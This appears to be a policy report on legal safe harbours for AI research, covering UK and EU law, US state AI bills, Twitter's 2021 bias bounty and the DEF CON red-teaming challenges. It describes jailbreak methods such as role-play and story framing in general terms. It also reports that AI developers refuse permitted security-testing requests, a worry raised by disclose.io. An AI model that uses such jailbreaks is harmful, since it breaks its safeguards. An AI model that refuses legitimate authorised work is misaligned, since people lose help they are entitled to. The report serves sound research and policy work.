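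Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access a crime and has no defence for good-faith research. The Home Office, which is responsible for the law, invites outsiders to report flaws in its own systems but tells them not to "break any applicable law". In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised a statutory defence for researchers who follow certain safeguards, according to Computing's *Government to reform Computer Misuse Act* (2025).

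Those safeguards may exclude nearly all researchers. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, based on sources briefed on the proposals in May 2026, reported that the defence would cover only scanning internet-connected systems. Researchers would have to stop once they identified a flaw, before confirming that it was real. They would also have to be British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council, and carry out the tests themselves. About 300 people, or 0.4 per cent of the sector's workforce, held that accreditation.

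The researcher in the travel example would probably fail the first condition, since changing a booking number while logged in is not scanning. Even if it counted as scanning, she would have to report a suspicion without the evidence that companies usually demand. It is also unclear whether the rule on testing in person would let her use an AI agent.

The government worries that a broad defence would give criminals legal cover. Industry groups reply that countries with more permissive laws have not reported trouble prosecuting hackers. This is weak evidence, because Portugal's law is months old and Belgium's has been in force for less than four years. However, criminals would struggle to use the Belgian law as cover, because someone who steals data and demands money breaks several of its conditions and is unlikely to have met the 24-hour deadline for notifying the authorities.

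The defence was still only a promise in December 2026. The Home Office has linked it to a National Security Bill, which Martin (2026) described as forthcoming on 3 December in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*. Six days later, the government announced that the defence would let "cyber security companies" test organisations' defences (Cabinet Office, *Security Minister issues Call to Action at a moment of "national reckoning"*, 2026). The National Cyber Action Plan, launched the same day, does not specify who would qualify, as Martin noted in *UK launches long-delayed National Cyber Action Plan*. If the government means only companies, the defence will not protect independent bug hunters.

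### Security flaws and harmful answers

Legislators wrote these laws with security flaws in mind. Belgium defines a vulnerability as a weakness or flaw in a technology product or service "that can be exploited by a cyber threat". European Union law defines a cyber threat as anything that could harm computer systems, their users or other people. How much AI research these definitions cover depends on the kind of fault being studied.

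If the travel company's assistant can be tricked into revealing another passenger's booking, that is a vulnerability by any reading, because an attacker can use it to steal data. The smuggling advice is harder to classify. A smuggler exploits a weakness in the assistant's safeguards, and other passengers could be hurt, but the computer system keeps working as designed and nobody gains access to anything. A researcher could reasonably argue that the Belgian definition covers it, but she could not count on winning. If the assistant gives worse help to customers with foreign names, an attacker has nothing to exploit, and the definition almost certainly does not apply. Germany's draft raises the same difficulty because it referred to a weakness or other security risk in a computer system.

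Belgium's law excuses a list of criminal offences, but a researcher who questions an AI assistant through her own account often would not need that protection. Her main risks are a contract claim and the loss of her account, and the law does not require a company to keep her as a customer.

### When the image itself is illegal

A safe harbour for hacking can work by treating good-faith access as lawful, but that does not help when the output of a test is itself illegal, as child sexual abuse images are. A strict liability offence has at least one element for which the prosecution does not have to prove a guilty state of mind. Many image offences are not fully strict, because the accused must know something about what the image is, but a good motive is no defence unless the law specifically provides one. A tester who checks whether an AI model will produce such an image knows what she is looking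 for, so she may have committed a serious crime if the model's safeguards fail.

British law already prohibits making, possessing or distributing these images, including AI-generated ones. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) acknowledged that companies were therefore "legally blocked" from testing whether their models could produce them, or faced significant legal risk if they did. The same problem affected tests for extreme pornography and for intimate images made without the subject's consent. Developers could not find out when their safeguards failed or check that a fix had worked.

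The UK's Crime and Policing Act 2026 provides a "technology testing defence" for people whom the government authorises. Before anyone can use it, the Secretary of State must write regulations and both Houses of Parliament must approve them. The Secretary of State can then authorise particular testers without another vote, attach conditions, charge fees, and suspend or withdraw permission. The regulations may also make it an offence, punishable by a fine, for an authorised tester to break the conditions. The government announced in *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* that it would be able to choose AI developers and charities as testers, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which tracks abuse images online.

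The Act became law on 29 April 2026. It allows ministers to create the defence but does not itself authorise anyone to test. Only certain provisions came into force on 29 June, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). Testers should assume that the ordinary criminal law applies until they have an authorisation under approved regulations.

The same Act makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply an AI model or other tool designed to produce child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* marks this offence as not yet in force. People who act to prevent, detect or investigate crime have a defence. An independent researcher might argue that her testing helps to prevent crime, but she would have to prove it after being charged. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026) presents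 the testing defence as the way relevant organisations can lawfully possess such tools, for example to find out what they can do.

Authorising named testers makes more sense here than for ordinary security research. If anyone could claim a research defence, people caught with abuse images would say they had been testing a model. Copies of the images could also harm real children whose likenesses appear in them. But authorisation lets ministers decide who may check the models. If they authorised mainly developers, the public would depend on companies' tests of their own products. An academic who suspected that a company had missed something would have to apply for permission or report it to an authorised body.

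American federal law also covers computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from photographs of a real child. The main federal statute gives a narrow defence to someone who possessed fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to law enforcement, without showing them to anyone else. This could help someone who came across an image by accident, but it is poorly suited to deliberate testing, because a developer needs to know how often a safeguard fails and may need more than one person to examine the results. Neither a company's safe harbour nor the Justice Department's policy on hacking charges applies to this crime.

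### Evaluators under the European code

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a protection written for AI testing. The European Commission published the code in July 2025 to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter applies to the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Developers that sign the chapter agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate such a model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they cannot find anyone suitable. They also agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model after its release.

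Signatories promise not to retaliate against these evaluators in court (a legal safe harbour) or by technical means such as cutting off their access (a technical safe harbour). In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse people's data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure, which can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days, a much firmer limit than those in IBM's policy and Belgian law.

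However, the promise covers evaluators whom the developer has admitted under its own criteria. A researcher who opens an ordinary account and finds a problem on her own is not clearly included. The code also concentrates on large-scale dangers, such as help with biological weapons, so a study of whether a travel assistant treats some customers worse would probably not qualify. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused. The code also does not change the law on illegal images.

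### American state bills

State laws on advanced AI in the United States mostly regulate large developers, which must publish safety plans and report serious incidents. disclose.io, a project that publishes standard safe harbour wording, examined ten such bills from seven states in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026). Four had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The ten bills created no offence for researchers, but they also lacked a safe harbour for authorised, good-faith security research that uses an AI model.

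disclose.io worries that developers who must plan for AI-assisted cyberattacks will have another reason to refuse requests from people who use AI to test other systems, such as a consultant examining a client's network. A bill in Michigan, for example, would require developers to plan for any cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model", without distinguishing a criminal from a consultant whose client has given permission.

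California's law and others modelled on it concern catastrophes that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. No ordinary security test comes near that. disclose.io accepts this, but argues that developers will restrict the abilities that could in theory lead to such an event, and that consultants need those same abilities. It presents this as an inference, and acknowledges that AI companies were already refusing requests that looked like hacking before legislators drafted any of these laws. Showing that the laws had made matters worse would require evidence that refusals rose after they took effect.

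The Californian wording covers attacks that a model carries out with "no meaningful human oversight". This clearly excludes a consultant who directs every step, but it may not exclude one who leaves an AI agent to scan a client's network overnight. In that case, only the high threshold for harm would distinguish the scan from the events the law describes.

Connecticut's law is the most helpful to researchers. It defines a cyberattack as access that is unauthorised, or goes beyond what was authorised, and that impairs the integrity or availability of data or a system. A test that the client has approved therefore cannot be a cyberattack. On this wording, the researcher did not commit one either when she looked at a booking, even without the travel company's permission, because she changed nothing and the site kept running. But the definition only determines what developers have to plan for,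 so an AI company could still refuse to help her or close her account for asking.

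## Twitter's 2021 bounty for algorithmic bias

In July 2021 Twitter offered prizes to people who could show that its image-cropping algorithm harmed someone. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) describes this as the first publicly known bias bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for evidence that an AI system treats some people unfairly. An unfair crop gives an attacker nothing to exploit, and Twitter warned that its ordinary security bounty would close any report of one as "Not Applicable". The company therefore had to decide for itself what counted as a harm and how to compare harms.

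### How the algorithm chose a crop

Twitter cropped large photos to fit the previews in people's feeds. A machine-learning model trained on records of where people look in pictures gave each point on a grid a saliency score, a prediction of how strongly that point would attract the eye. The software then trimmed the photo's height or width so that the highest-scoring point stayed in the preview.

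In September 2020 users began to complain that Twitter's image-cropping software preferred white faces. According to Kayser-Bril's *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward*, one user showed that it consistently cropped Barack Obama out of a picture of him with a white politician. Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes of Twitter's decision to open up its image-cropping algorithm* (2021) reported that the most popular posts received hundreds of thousands of likes and retweets. Other users complained of crops that showed a woman's body instead of her head. But a user who ran 92 comparisons with portraits on plain white backgrounds found that the software preferred Black faces.

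Twitter's own researchers then tested the model on a larger scale. In *Image Cropping on Twitter*, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021) used photos of celebrities in four groups: Black women, Black men, white women and white men. For each pair of groups, they placed a random photo from each side by side and noted which one contained the highest-scoring point, repeating this 10,000 times. With no bias, that point would fall in each group's photo about half the time, but when white women were paired with Black men, it fell in the woman's photo 63.5 per cent of the time. Overall, the model strongly favoured women over men and, by a smaller margin, white people over Black people.

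The photos' backgrounds may explain part of the racial gap. When the researchers scored each photo separately before comparing them, the preference for white men over Black men reversed, and the preference for white women shrank. Most of the celebrity photos had dark backgrounds, against which light skin stands out. Contrast would also fit the opposite result on white backgrounds. Yee and colleagues called this explanation speculative and said contrast would not excuse the outcome.

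They found little sign that the model tended to crop photos to women's bodies. In 100 photos of each gender, chosen because they probably showed more than a face, at most three crops missed the head, usually because of something like a number on a sports shirt.

The researchers also identified a problem they called argmax bias. The software always picks the face with the higher score, even when two scores are almost equal, so the same person appears in every preview of that photo. The researchers recommended that Twitter stop cropping by saliency and give users more control. Twitter began showing standard photos uncropped on its mobile app in May 2021.

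### One week to find more harms

The bounty ran from 30 July to 6 August. Twitter's *Algorithmic bias bounty challenge* (2021) invited anyone with a HackerOne account to examine the model and the cropping code. Each entry needed a written account of the harm, the entrant's estimate of its score, and code the judges could use to reproduce the result. It also had to add substantially to what Twitter's researchers had already published.

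Entrants ran the code on their own computers at Twitter's invitation. Unlike the researchers in Sandvig v. Barr, they did not need fake accounts, and so they avoided most of the legal risk that usually comes with testing someone else's algorithm.

Four judges from AI and computer security, including the hacker Peiter "Mudge" Zatko, graded the entries. First prize was $3,500, second $1,000 and third $500. The most innovative entry and the most widely applicable one each won $1,000. Twitter received more than 30 entries, most of which won nothing. The $7,000 in prizes averaged less than $235 per entry, or less than $12 an hour if the average entry took 20 hours.

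### Scoring an entry

Twitter's rubric assigned points to each kind of harm. Harm from ordinary photos earned more points than harm that required a doctored image. Stereotyping, denigration and under-representation earned more than damage to someone's reputation, finances or state of mind. The judges then considered how severe the harm was, how many people it affected, how likely it was, how well the entrant had argued that it mattered, and how clearly the evidence showed it. For doctored images, they considered how easy the attack was instead of likelihood. They could also reward creativity.

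One entry, Verő's *The Rich the Poor and the Attractive*, tested the model on photos of household objects and rooms from around the world, labelled by family income. In each of 31 categories, Verő paired photos from the poorest quarter of homes with photos from the richest. The model tended to favour poorer families' rooms, apparently because they were more cluttered, and richer families' possessions, which were shinier or had logos. The table gives Verő's own estimate of the score.

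| Item | Verő's reasoning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyping | Crops focus on clutter or on expensive objects | 20 |
| Under-representation | Poorer families' possessions appear less often | 20 |
| Erasure | Crops exaggerate the place of richer people's lives | 15 |
| Reputation | Crops misrepresent poorer people's homes | 8 |
| **Base score** | | **63** |
| Severity | Harm along one characteristic, income | 1.2 |
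| People affected | Potentially every user | 1.3 |
| Likelihood | Probably happened daily | 1.3 |
| Justification | Promising but preliminary results | 1.0 |
| Clarity | Others could reproduce the work | 1.5 |
| **Sum of multipliers** | | **6.3** |
| **Total** | 63 × 6.3, before any points for creativity | **396.9** |

Another entrant found that the model preferred Latin script to most other scripts. *Language bias in an image cropping algorithm* (mattjdavis) scores the same evidence at 93 if the harm counts as erasure and 124 if it counts as "ex-nomination", which means treating one group as the human norm. An entrant who claimed both harms could have asked for a score of 217.

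The multipliers for the two entries add up to almost the same figure, 6.3 and 6.2, but Verő's total is over three times as high because Verő claimed four kinds of harm and the other entrant claimed one at a time. The judges may have corrected for this, but Twitter did not publish their scores.

### What the winners found

Bogdan Kulynych, a doctoral student in security and privacy, won first prize. He generated artificial faces, altered their features to raise the saliency score, and examined what had changed. In 37 per cent of cases, the model responded better to skin that was lighter, warmer or higher in contrast, according to ZDNet's *Could bug bounties help find biased algorithms?* It responded better to more stereotypically feminine features in a quarter of cases, to younger faces in 18 per cent, and to slimmer faces in 18 per cent.

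Altering one face avoids a weakness of the celebrity study, in which two photos could differ in pose and background as well as in race or gender. But Kulynych's 37 per cent combines skin colour with contrast, so the figure cannot be used to tell which of them the model responded to. The face generator may also have been biased about what makes someone look young or feminine.

Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* describes the other winners. The second-placed entry, from the company HALT AI, found that the model rarely picked people with white hair in group photos, and also examined how it treated people with disabilities. The third-placed entry found that the model favoured English over Arabic text in memes. The entry named most innovative found that the model favoured emojis with lighter skin, and the one named most widely applicable showed that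 adding a simple border to a picture could defeat the cropping.

Several entrants reported similar harms. A security bounty would usually pay only the first person to report a flaw, but in research on bias a second result from a different method is useful. HALT AI's finding about white hair supported Kulynych's finding about age, and Twitter paid for both.

Kulynych acknowledged that a week was short and that fast work could produce false positives. Built In's *Should Your Company Put a Bounty on Biased Algorithms?* quoted him as saying that speed was still valuable because harmful software "would not sit there for years" while researchers collected rigorous proof.

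The bounty did not lead Twitter to repair the model. The company was already moving away from saliency cropping, and it concluded that the biases were embedded in the model and often came from its training data. It said it would use the rubric in its own risk assessments and encouraged other companies to adapt it.

Twitter laid off most of its machine-learning ethics staff in November 2022, shortly after Elon Musk bought the company, and has not run another public bias bounty. Rumman Chowdhury, whose team had organised the contest, went on to lead Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that runs public tests of AI. Organisers of the Twitter contest also founded Bias Buccaneers, which offered $16,000 in 2022 for models that could label artificial faces by skin tone, perceived gender and age. Kucenko and colleagues found no announcement of the winners.

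### The Algorithmic Justice League's design choices

In January 2022 Kenway and colleagues examined whether the bounties used in security could work for algorithmic harms. They interviewed HackerOne's chief executive and chief technology officer, people who had run Hack the Pentagon, and other practitioners. They also reviewed the literature and wrote a case study of Twitter's contest. Their evidence is therefore much stronger on security than on bias, where there were few programmes to study. Rockstar Games had paid for reports of systematic errors in software that flagged players as cheats, and Facebook and Google had paid for reports of data abuse.

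The researchers broke a bounty down into a set of design choices, a framework that Kucenko and colleagues later used to compare bias bounties. The table applies it to Twitter's bounty.

| Design choice | Options | Twitter's contest |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Only those that consent, or others too | Twitter only, with its consent |
| Payment | No money, bounties, a contract or a job | Prizes for the five best entries |
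| Publication | After a delay, by agreement or never | After a delay, without needing approval |
| Participants | Anyone, or invited researchers | Anyone with a HackerOne account |
| Management | A platform, the company or both | Both |
| Duration | Continuous or time-limited | One week |
| Scope | Narrow or broad | One algorithm, many kinds of harm |
| Access | Public tools only, or extra access | Model and code |

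Researchers who test a company's systems without its consent have no safe harbour. The Algorithmic Justice League called for greater protection for such research and for a guarantee that some findings would become public. It argued that platforms such as HackerOne tend to favour the companies that pay them when deciding what to publish. Twitter's publication terms were better than those of many security bounties.

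The League also wanted organisers to recruit more widely, pay people fairly and value non-technical skills too. People studying algorithmic harm had far fewer shared tools and much less training to draw on than security researchers, who had built up both over years. Companies would also need staff and procedures for acting on reports, which the League called "digestive systems". Twitter had a team that could judge the entries, but lost most of it 15 months later.

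### Who defines harm, who sets the scope and who gets paid

Kenway and colleagues criticised Twitter for not defining its terms clearly or justifying the weights in its rubric. The Latin-script entry supports this criticism, because its score rose by a third when the entrant renamed the harm. They also objected that extra credit for harms affecting more people would discourage research on harms to small groups, such as transgender people. On the entrants' arithmetic, this credit had a small effect on scores. If Verő had scored 1.0 instead of 1.3 for people affected, the total would have fallen by 5 per cent, from 396.9 to 378, whereas leaving out one kind of harm could lower a total by far more.

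Kucenko and colleagues describe a stricter definition, taken from a method by Globus-Harris and colleagues. A participant has to identify a group for whom a model performs badly and supply a better model for that group. The organiser checks the improvement on data the participant has not seen and pays according to the size of the improvement and of the group. If a group makes up 5 per cent of users and the new model cuts the group's error rate from 20 to 12 per cent, the overall error rate falls by 0.4 percentage points. Nobody has to argue about whether that is an improvement, but the same reduction for a group half the size would count for half as much. The method also needs correct answers to measure errors against, and there is no correct answer to the question of whose face belongs in an image preview.

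The choice of algorithm was a more serious limitation. Kayser-Bril called the cropping tool "relatively unimportant" and pointed out that the systems for ordering people's feeds and targeting adverts stayed closed. Twitter risked little by inviting more criticism of the cropping tool, because users had already exposed its faults and the company had published a critical study of it and partly withdrawn the tool. The tool was suitable for trying out a new rubric, but the bounty showed little about whether a company would open up a system it depended on.

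Few companies seem likely to follow Twitter's example. Kucenko and colleagues, who searched in November 2024, found that Twitter was still the only company to have run a bias bounty on its own AI tool, although the market research firm Forrester had predicted that many major companies would offer bias bounties or similar programmes in 2022. Bugcrowd sells private bias assessments, in which selected researchers test a client's model. The client decides the scope and how to score severity, and outsiders may never learn the results.

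Kulynych raised a related objection, that a bounty for bias assumes the system should exist. A facial recognition system could work equally well for everyone and still invade their privacy. Participants in a workshop reported in *Bound by the Bounty* (2023) wanted queer communities to own bias bounties, because companies that run their own have a conflict of interest. They also worried that taking part could expose someone's sexuality or gender identity against their will. Community ownership would help with the choice of questions, but a community would still need access to the system, which usually only the company can grant.

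Prizes can also take the place of redress. Twitter said it wanted to reward people who had historically done this work for free, but the users who had exposed the problem in 2020 received nothing for it. Their original discovery could no longer win because entries had to go beyond Twitter's paper. The contest also offered nothing to people whom the software had repeatedly cropped out of photos.

A security bounty doesn't compensate victims either. A customer whose passport details leak must rely on the company, a regulator or a court. Those routes are often weak for victims of algorithmic harm, as Kayser-Bril argued about regulators. The Algorithmic Justice League's *Community Reporting of Algorithmic System Harms (CRASH) Project* gives the example of a teacher who loses a job after an automated assessment. The teacher needs an explanation, and perhaps a lawyer, much more than a chance to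 compete for a $3,500 prize for the best analysis of the software.

### Public tests of language models

The largest public exercise to follow Twitter's took place at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023. The nonprofit SeedAI, Humane Intelligence and DEF CON's AI Village invited visitors to try to make eight language models misbehave. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people held more than 17,000 conversations on 21 topics, according to OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). The *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data* shows that they submitted 6,384 attempts and that the judges accepted 2,702, or about 42 per cent.

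Faulty arithmetic was the easiest result to obtain, with 76 per cent of submissions judged successful. ITPro Today's *Hackers competed to uncover AI chatbots’ weaknesses* reported rates of 61 per cent for false geographical information and 45 per cent for false legal information. Asking a model to play a role or write a story often worked. So did stating something untrue with authority, which people may also do by accident.

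These rates describe the attempts people chose to submit, so they don't show how often the models fail in everyday use. The published conversations did not identify each model's maker, and some models had extra safety filters while others had little safety training. The data could therefore show the public common weaknesses but not which product was safest. Such events may still benefit those who take part. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) lists public awareness of how generative AI fails as one aim of inviting people to test it.

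The 2024 event focused on one model, OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) explains that the 495 participants had to report flaws systematically instead of collecting individual prompts that worked. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how a panel from the model's safety programme paid participants who showed that the model's public documentation needed to change. The judges had a clearer question to answer than Twitter's judges did, because they could compare the model's behaviour with what its makers had written about it.

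In May 2024, Humane Intelligence also started a planned series of ten bias bounties, supported by Google.org. The first, worth about $10,000, used data from the 2023 event. Beginners looked for gaps in the data and wrote prompts that produced harmful answers, while advanced entrants built models to predict which prompts would succeed. Two more contests that year dealt with extremist images and with choosing sites for tree planting in India. That November, the organisation and Singapore's government held a red-teaming challenge on harms specific to Asian cultures and languages. The University of Tokyo's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2024) contrasts this with the mostly Western focus of earlier work.

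Kucenko and colleagues found that winners of the bias bounties mostly had quantitative backgrounds, often in AI, even though the contests were open to everyone. The tree-planting bounty was a partial exception, as it had a winner from ecology and a level that asked for an essay instead of code.

The US Department of Defense ran a bias bounty and a more specialised exercise. Nextgov's *Pentagon’s new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems* (2024) reported that the bounty opened on 29 January 2024 and asked members of the public in the United States to find discriminatory answers from an open-source chatbot in situations relevant to the military. It required no coding and offered $24,000 in total, including $250 for each person who passed the qualifying stage. Keith Hoodlet, a security professional, won the $9,000 first prize. The model had discriminated against pregnant women and often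 answered "yes, sir!" as if a superior officer were a man. The department promised a second bias bounty, but Kucenko and colleagues found no information about one.

In a later pilot, more than 200 people, including military clinicians and health analysts, tested three language models that gave medical advice and summarised patients' notes. They reported over 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases, according to OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*. That figure is not comparable with the 138 valid flaws from Hack the Pentagon, because it may include duplicates and mistakes. But clinicians are much better placed than most bug hunters to notice when a summary leaves out something a doctor needs to know.

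Humane Intelligence has continued with more specialised bounties. One on accessibility ran from 6 October to 7 November 2025 and had design and data tracks, according to Humane Intelligence's *Insights*. That December the organisation announced a programme called Bias Bounties at Scale and released its red-teaming software under an open-source licence. Other groups with access to the models can use the software to run their own tests without waiting for a company to hold a contest.

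## The proposal to protect research on AI behaviour

Anyone with an account can test a commercial AI model without waiting for a company to hold a contest, but doing so will often break the developer's terms. In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues asked AI developers to promise not to take legal action against people who do this research in good faith, and not to close their accounts. Academics, journalists, artists and lawyers signed an open letter making the same requests, according to ETCentric's *Researchers Call for Safe Harbor for the Evaluation of AI Tools*.

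The 23 co-authors wanted to avoid what had happened in social media research, where platforms had suspended researchers' accounts and sent researchers legal threats. They pointed out that AI developers have even more control, because outsiders can read many social media posts without the platform's help, while most prominent AI models require an account and their answers are not public.

### What seven developers allowed in 2024

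Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven developers. All seven had a usage policy, and most prohibited common safety tests, such as jailbreaking a model or getting it to write hate speech. But Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, allowed deliberate attacks on its model if the tester immediately reported any harmful output. The table shows the policies as of March 2024.

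| Developer | Legal protection for outside researchers | Explained how it enforced its rules | Gave users reasons | Allowed appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security, and some academic research on model safety | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google | None for research on model behaviour | No | Yes | No |
| Anthropic | Security only, at its discretion | Yes | No | No |
| Inflection | None | No | Yes | Yes |
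| Meta | Security only, at its discretion | No | No | No |
| Midjourney | None | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | Permission to attack the model, but no explicit legal promise | No | No | No |

Anthropic and Meta each reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher had acted in good faith. This makes a safe harbour much weaker, because the company can read the findings before deciding whether the protection applies.

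Developers did not always enforce their terms. Longpre and colleagues describe OpenAI as often lax, but they also knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, with Midjourney suspending the most. Longpre and colleagues withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders cannot check how many cases there were or whether the companies had other reasons for the suspensions.

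They did describe the case of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author whose research on copying by Midjourney's image generator also came up in the copyright petition. Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. The company gave no refunds, so opening new accounts soon cost hundreds of dollars, and it made this more awkward by banning credit cards and email addresses.

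Midjourney then changed its terms to threaten suspension or legal action over such research, according to Longpre and colleagues. Under its terms, if a user knowingly infringed copyright and this cost the company money, it would "come find You and collect that money from You". A researcher could reasonably fear this clause, because showing that a model copies films requires making it produce the copies.

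Researchers also told Longpre and colleagues that the uncertainty affected their choice of work. Some might test milder attacks, or text instead of more disturbing images. Others shared their findings only with close contacts. Researchers also had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped people get into its access programmes. In a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre added that some researchers worried about their chances of working for the companies they tested.

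This evidence comes from informal conversations among people who had chosen to do the research. It shows that the fear existed, but not how common it was, and it leaves out anyone the terms had deterred from doing it.

### The two promises

Most of the wording of the proposed legal promise comes from security safe harbours. The main change is that it would cover research into any behaviour that the developer's usage policy prohibits. If the policy bans instructions for making weapons, for example, a researcher could test whether the model provides them. The developer would also agree not to threaten her with legal action, and it could not be the sole judge of whether she acted in good faith. In return, she would have to follow the developer's disclosure rules.

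The open letter asked for a safe harbour that would "indemnify" good-faith research, as quoted in DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024). Indemnifying someone usually means covering their losses, but the proposed wording does not promise that. As under the Gold Standard, a researcher sued by a third party would still have to pay her own lawyer.

Longpre and colleagues give a recent example of a developer using such arguments in court. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI responded that the newspaper's testing of its model amounted to hacking. The case shows that a developer may describe unwelcome testing as an attack. But OpenAI was defending itself against a large claim, so its response is not evidence that it would sue an academic.

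The technical promise is less firm, because a company that uses automated enforcement cannot rule out suspending a good-faith researcher by mistake. The developer would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise such researchers' accounts. It would also agree not to use its own interests as a reason to restrict research, and to reinstate researchers it had wrongly penalised.

Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to tell researchers from attackers. An independent organisation could approve researchers before they start, or the developer could offer a fair appeal after suspending them.

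### One researcher, two routes

Suppose a university researcher wants to measure how often an AI model gives advice on smuggling when the question is part of a short story. She plans to send 600 prompts over three weeks. On the ninth day, the developer's automated system flags her account.

If the developer used independent approval, the researcher would have shown her plan to an approved organisation, perhaps her own university, before she started. The organisation would have given her an access key that the developer could trace back to it. When the system flagged the key, the developer could ask the university about the work instead of closing an anonymous account. The university would be responsible for any misuse of its keys, even if she had lent hers to a friend who used it to write phishing emails.

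Under the appeal method, she would have registered the project with the developer in advance, giving her name, affiliation, access key, colleagues, timetable and any sensitive topics. Once the system flagged her account, the developer would look up the registration and check three things:

- whether she belongs to a recognised research institution
- whether her prompts match the topics and dates she registered
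- whether there is any sign that she has broken the disclosure rules, for example by publishing a flaw too early

If she passed, she would normally keep her account. The developer could still suspend the account over other concerns, but would then have to give its reasons to her supervisor or institution.

Now suppose 20 of her prompts asked about explosives, which she had not listed. The developer suspends her account, and she appeals. Ideally, an impartial reviewer would decide whether explosives were close enough to her topic, and the developer could ask the head of her department to vouch for the work. Longpre and colleagues suggest a time limit of about 30 days. If the appeal took that long, she would get her account back on day 39 of a project she had planned to finish on day 21. If the developer had changed the model by then, she could not safely combine her old results with new ones.

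Advance approval would probably avoid this interruption, but she would have to find an organisation willing to take responsibility for her and wait before starting. The appeal method also requires her to plan ahead, because the developer could suspend an unregistered account without considering an exemption. Neither method does much to protect someone who notices a dangerous answer during ordinary use and tries a few more prompts to see whether it happens again.

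### Misusers who pose as researchers

The main objection to these promises is that people who want to misuse a model will claim to be researchers, and developers have good reason to worry about this. McPhillips (2026) reported in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that Anthropic blocked multiple accounts whose use of its models could have supported the development of biological weapons. Tom's Guide called the users researchers in its headline, *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, and a request from a working scientist can still be harmful.

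Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on what people do, not on what they call themselves. Their conduct would be judged afterwards, and anyone who had broken the law or the disclosure rules would lose the protection. According to an earlier proposal for social media research, on which they drew, such a safe harbour would enable no more misuse than having none.

This defence of the legal promise is convincing because a promise not to sue offers almost nothing to a fraudster who uses a jailbreak to write phishing emails. He is probably hiding his identity and committing crimes that the developer cannot excuse. To claim protection, he would have to identify himself and report the jailbreak, which would help the developer block it.

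The reply is weaker for account suspensions. Developers suspend accounts to prevent the next harmful answer, and a judgement made afterwards comes too late for that. How much the delay matters depends on the answer. If a model has written one phishing email, the developer can still close the account before the sender gets a thousand more. But if it has explained how to make a virus more dangerous, the user still has the explanation after the account is closed. Even an honest researcher might store it carelessly, and somebody else could steal it.

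The output itself may also be illegal, as with images of child abuse. Longpre and colleagues recommend that governments provide guidance and, where appropriate, safe harbours for such testing.

The proposal's registration scheme partly addresses the problem because it identifies researchers before anyone has to judge their conduct. A developer could go further and vary the checks by subject. Registration might be enough for research on bias or bad travel advice, while research on the few subjects where a single answer could be very dangerous would require approval and a controlled test system.

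Anthropic already does something similar for biological threats. Accepted applicants to its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* receive a set of harmful questions and free access to a version of the model set aside for authorised testing, which should make their requests easier to distinguish from real threats. However, Anthropic chooses the participants, and they need its consent to publish a jailbreak, even one it has fixed. Longpre and colleagues wanted independent reviewers because companies might favour researchers who share their views.

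Longpre and colleagues believe the benefits of wider testing would outweigh any additional misuse, but they acknowledge that others may disagree and that the question needs more empirical research.

### The cost of reviews and the choice of reviewers

An invented example shows how much work reviewing appeals could involve. Suppose a developer suspends 1,000 accounts in a month for requesting dangerous information, and 20 of them belong to genuine researchers who all appeal. If a tenth of the other 980 users also appeal, falsely claiming to be researchers, the reviewers receive 118 appeals. At three hours each, these would take 354 hours, or more than a month's work for two full-time employees. If the reviewers rejected 95 per cent of the false claims, about five people would wrongly get their accounts back.

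Requiring registration would reduce the work and the number of mistakes. Suppose 15 of the 20 researchers had registered in advance, along with five impostors. The reviewers would have only 20 appeals to consider, taking 60 hours, and would probably catch all five impostors. But the five researchers who had not registered would lose their accounts.

A large AI developer could easily afford either version. Delegating approval would move much of the work to universities and nonprofits, which Longpre and colleagues expect to help in exchange for wider access to the models. A university would need people who could judge requests about subjects such as nerve agents. Because it would be responsible for misuse, it would have an incentive to approve its own established staff and turn away strangers.

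If developers chose the reviewing organisations, they could leave out their critics. To prevent this, Longpre and colleagues suggested that the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, an American programme that shares computing and other resources with researchers, help to choose the organisations. They wanted these to include universities in other countries and nonprofits that build or study open AI models. The University of Michigan had already acted as a similar intermediary in social media research, for access to Meta's user data.

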